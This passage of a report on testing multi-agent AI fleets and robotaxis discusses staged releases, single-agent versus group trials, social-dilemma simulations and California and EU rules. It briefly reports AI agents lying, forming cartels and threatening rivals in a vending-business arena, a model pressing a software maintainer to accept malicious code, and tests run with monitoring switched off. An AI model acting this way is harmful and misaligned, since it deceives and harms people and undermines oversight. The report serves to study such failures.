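The swings fade almost at once with eight pumps but never fade with sixteen. An operator who added pumps two at a time would see the swings take longer to fade after each addition, and could stop at 12.

A fleet can reach some limits without such warning, as Floyd and Jacobson's routers did. A help desk that looks healthy on ordinary days can also be vulnerable to a long surge, so the company should repeat the shock test at each stage.

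The company should write down its stopping points before the release begins. For example, it might agree to remove robots if the chargers are overloaded more than 2% of the time, or if any deadlock lasts ten minutes. Once a service is earning money, managers have reasons to explain away a bad week. Waymo has alerts for help requests and a team of incident managers on duty around the clock, but an alert is also most useful if somebody has decided beforehand how to respond.

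A software update changes every copy, so it should go through the testing stages again. Waymo's first fix for the honking, for example, seems to have moved the problem into the street outside. While an update is partly released, old and new versions also interact, so the company has to test those interactions too.

Live stages can't replace simulation because they produce runs too slowly. If each day counts as one run, a month without a collective failure is still consistent with a failure rate as high as about one day in ten. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because days in the same warehouse resemble one another.

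### Predicting a group from one agent

Researchers disagree about whether an operator needs group trials. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, argue that measurements of a single agent can predict the group's behaviour, provided they are taken in the social context in which the agent acts. Anderson argues that a single-agent test might in theory bring out the same bad behaviour, but can't show how a wider swarm would develop or what it could do.

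Baumann and Starnini studied how a post spreads through 1,000 simulated social media users, all running on the small open model Mistral 7B. Each agent learns only how many accounts it follows and how many of those have shared the post, then decides whether to share it. If it declines, it decides again when another of its contacts shares the post. They tried four political posts on three kinds of network. In two of the networks, agents averaged two or five contacts. In the third, most had three to five, but a few had more than 100.

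They then measured the response of one agent. For every combination of *k* contacts and *m* sharing contacts, they asked the model 200 times and recorded f(m, k), the share of answers in favour of sharing. An agent gets a new chance to share each time *m* rises, so the probability that it has shared by the time *m* of its contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

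Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of sharing a post when one of its contacts has shared it, 20% when two have and 30% when three have. The probability that the agent has shared the post by the time three contacts have is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. A mean-field equation predicts how far the post spreads from these probabilities.

The predictions closely matched full runs in which every agent ran on a language model, including the number of initial sharers a post needed to spread widely. Two posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

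The match depended on measuring the number of contacts as well as the fraction that had shared. An agent shared at most 1% of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had. When Baumann and Starnini averaged over the number of contacts, their predictions for the most uneven network were off by an average of 17 to 38 percentage points, and their predictions for the sparsest network did not include a cascade that reached most of the agents. Predictions based on a response measured in one large group were also poor. Baumann and Starnini could not correct the error with a factor calculated from the network, because the error's size and direction depended on the post.

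This success was to be expected, as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge. The agents have no memory and see only the post and two numbers, so a complete table of their responses to those numbers describes them fully. Deployed agents, however, remember earlier encounters, read one another's arguments and may have different instructions. The researchers suggest adding such factors to the measurement one by one, but the number of combinations grows quickly. And nobody can measure an agent's response to discoveries that no agent has made yet, of the kind that drove the Hugging Face attack.

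Prediction can also take more queries than a full run. Measurements covering up to 155 contacts took about two million queries per post. In a full run, an agent decides at most once per contact, so 1,000 agents with six contacts on average need at most about 6,000 queries, leaving aside repeated questions. Two million queries would be enough for more than 300 full runs. But if no agent has more than 15 contacts, the measurements take only 24,000 queries, about as many as four full runs, and the results can then be used to make predictions for any network within that limit.

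Group trials include whatever the agents respond to, but they cover only the group sizes, networks and tasks tested, and they need hundreds of runs to rule out rare failures. Near a threshold, neither group trials nor predictions from measured responses are reliable, because a small error in the measured response can change the prediction, and repeated trials can end differently.

For narrow, repeated decisions, such as which charger to use, measuring one agent carefully is probably enough to find the dangerous fleet sizes, and a few group runs can then check them. For agents with tools, memory and open-ended tasks, Anderson's view is more convincing. A mismatch between the prediction and a group run is useful because it means the agents are responding to something the measurement left out.

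### Hundreds of agents in social dilemmas

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to run large groups of agents. A language model writes a strategy in plain language and then turns it into a short program, so the model doesn't have to be asked for every move. A person can read the program before anyone deploys it, and hundreds of programs can play one another using almost no compute.

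The team prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write 9,216 strategies for three social dilemmas, which are games where each player gains by taking more but everyone loses if all do so. Half the prompts asked for a "Collective" strategy, which puts the group first, and half for a "Selfish" one. In the public goods game, players decide whether to contribute to a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally. In the collective risk game, at least half the players must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the third game, players harvest a resource that regrows.

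Willis and colleagues first tested each program alone, on every possible history of a seven-round game with three opponents. In the public goods game, Gemini's Collective strategies typically cooperated only if all three opponents had cooperated in the previous round, while Claude's and GPT's were closer to a rule of cooperating if at least one had.

The team then put strategies from one model together in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with every mix of Collective and Selfish, and drew 200 groups for each mix. In the resource game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mix. But in groups of 64, even an all-Collective group achieved only half of the possible welfare (the players' total reward, on a scale from the worst possible result to the best). Claude's and GPT's Collective strategies did well at every size. A tester who stopped at four agents would have ranked Gemini's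 strategies as the most robust.

Finally, the team simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. After 2,000 rounds of copying, average welfare over 100 independent runs was:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

Selfish strategies came to make up 81% to 91% of the population in the large groups. This is partly due to the games rather than the agents. A player who contributes one unit to the public fund gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64, so a player gains more by free-riding in the larger group.

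The method leaves out much of what makes fleets hard to test. The programs can't talk, use tools or rethink their strategy when they meet a situation their code doesn't cover. The models were their makers' cheaper ones and ran with little reasoning. Strategies from one model differ from one another, so these groups are less uniform than a fleet with one policy. Willis and colleagues report average welfare, which can hide occasional collapses in a mix that usually does well. Their 200 groups per mix would be enough to look for such collapses, since finding none in 200 would suggest a collapse rate below about 1.5%.

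### Cost, realism and danger

Group tests get expensive when every decision needs a language model. If 200 coding agents make 100 model calls each, 300 runs take six million calls. A tester can save money by running a few hundred small groups and a handful of large ones, but may miss thresholds that depend on group size. Replacing most agents with simple programs that imitate them is cheaper still, but the accuracy of the results depends on how closely the programs match the agents' behavior.

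Simulations can be unrealistic because they contain only the loops that their builders put in. A simulator without a crowded car park, for example, would not have produced the honking. Simulated copies can also behave more gently than real ones, as Gunter and colleagues' simulated line of cars did. It is sensible to check whether the simulator reproduces trouble that has already happened. If three dozen simulated cars can queue outside a car park without ever backing into one another's space, the simulator is incomplete.

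Live trials avoid these problems but can do harm, as happened with the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for those tests, and that the models were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks. During the UK institute's tests, Mythos 5 pressed a volunteer who maintained a public software project to accept malicious code. Testers of large groups need working monitors, a network that the agents can't leave, and somebody who can stop the run. Robotaxi companies can test more easily, by filling a closed site with cars at night and switching off the help desk for ten minutes.

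### What AI laboratories and trading firms test

AI laboratories publish most of their safety tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In August 2026, the only group tests Anderson found there were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses, and some basic tests of multi-agent capability in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5. Cards published since then may contain more.

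After Anthropic trained Claude to run businesses and resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds in the arena. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. A single-agent test could have missed much of this, because an agent alone has no rivals to threaten. The arena measures how agents treat competitors, but it does not show what happens when hundreds of copies share a codebase.

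Finance has had a more explicit duty to test since 2018. RTS 6, a regulation under the European Union's main financial markets law, MiFID II, requires investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them. The tests must ensure that an algorithm does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working when the market is under stress. Before deployment, the firm must also set limits, such as on the number and value of orders, which are much like the stopping points of a staged release. Once a year, it must check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months.

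These rules would catch some of the failures that matter for fleets, but each firm tests only its own algorithms. Two firms whose programs react alike to a falling price can both pass, and RTS 6 doesn't require them to test the programs together, even though a flash crash can involve many firms. The annual stress test measures whether a firm's systems can handle the load, not how the market responds to the firm.

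### California's rules and the size of a fleet

California adopted its current rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company to complete at least 50,000 test miles on public roads before deploying ordinary-sized vehicles. It doesn't specify how many vehicles must drive these miles, so one car driving all 50,000 would seem to count as much as 50 cars driving 1,000 each.

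The company must also describe its safety case, a structured argument that the vehicles are safe, under headings that include AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single safety standard covers all of automated driving, so the department asks companies to set out the methods they chose. A company could include fleet tests, but none of the headings is specifically about how its vehicles affect one another.

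After approval, a company needs a new application, with 25,000 more test miles, to use different types of road, enter new areas, change its hours or raise its top speed by more than 15 mph. It does not need one to add cars, so it could go from 100 cars to 1,000 on the same streets, even though each car would then meet copies of itself about ten times as often.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles can now respond to problems by ordering a company to run fewer autonomous vehicles in a particular area, and can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. In 2023 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). So when cars from the robotaxi company Cruise kept blocking streets and emergency crews that August, the department had to negotiate a voluntary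 50% cut in the fleet.

The department has already used its new powers. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, after the company's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones. This looks like one error repeated across the fleet rather than a feedback loop.

Companies must now also report each "immobilization" and note whether it involved several of their vehicles at once, which is the closest the reports come to a fleet-level measure. But a stop counts as an immobilization only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. The new reports would leave out nearly all the long stops during San Francisco's power cut, because the cars then drove on by themselves. The state's utilities commission still collects its own count of stoppages because,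 as Inside Global Tech points out, the new rules do not change its separate requirements.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that, after the power cut, Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings called for extra permit requirements for robotaxi companies once their fleets pass a certain size, to make sure they can deal with large-scale failures. The article gives no figure for the threshold. Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, also wants the federal government to require backup staff for remote assistance.

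A regulator can easily enforce a threshold by counting cars, without understanding their software, but the total number is probably the wrong thing to count. A thousand cars spread over ten cities meet each other less often than 300 in one district, and the fleet size at which a help desk fails depends on its staff. A limit per area would fit these mechanisms better, and the company could raise it by passing a shock test with the larger fleet. Koopman said that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. For a fleet, that proof would have to include how many cars would request help at once and how long the last one would wait.
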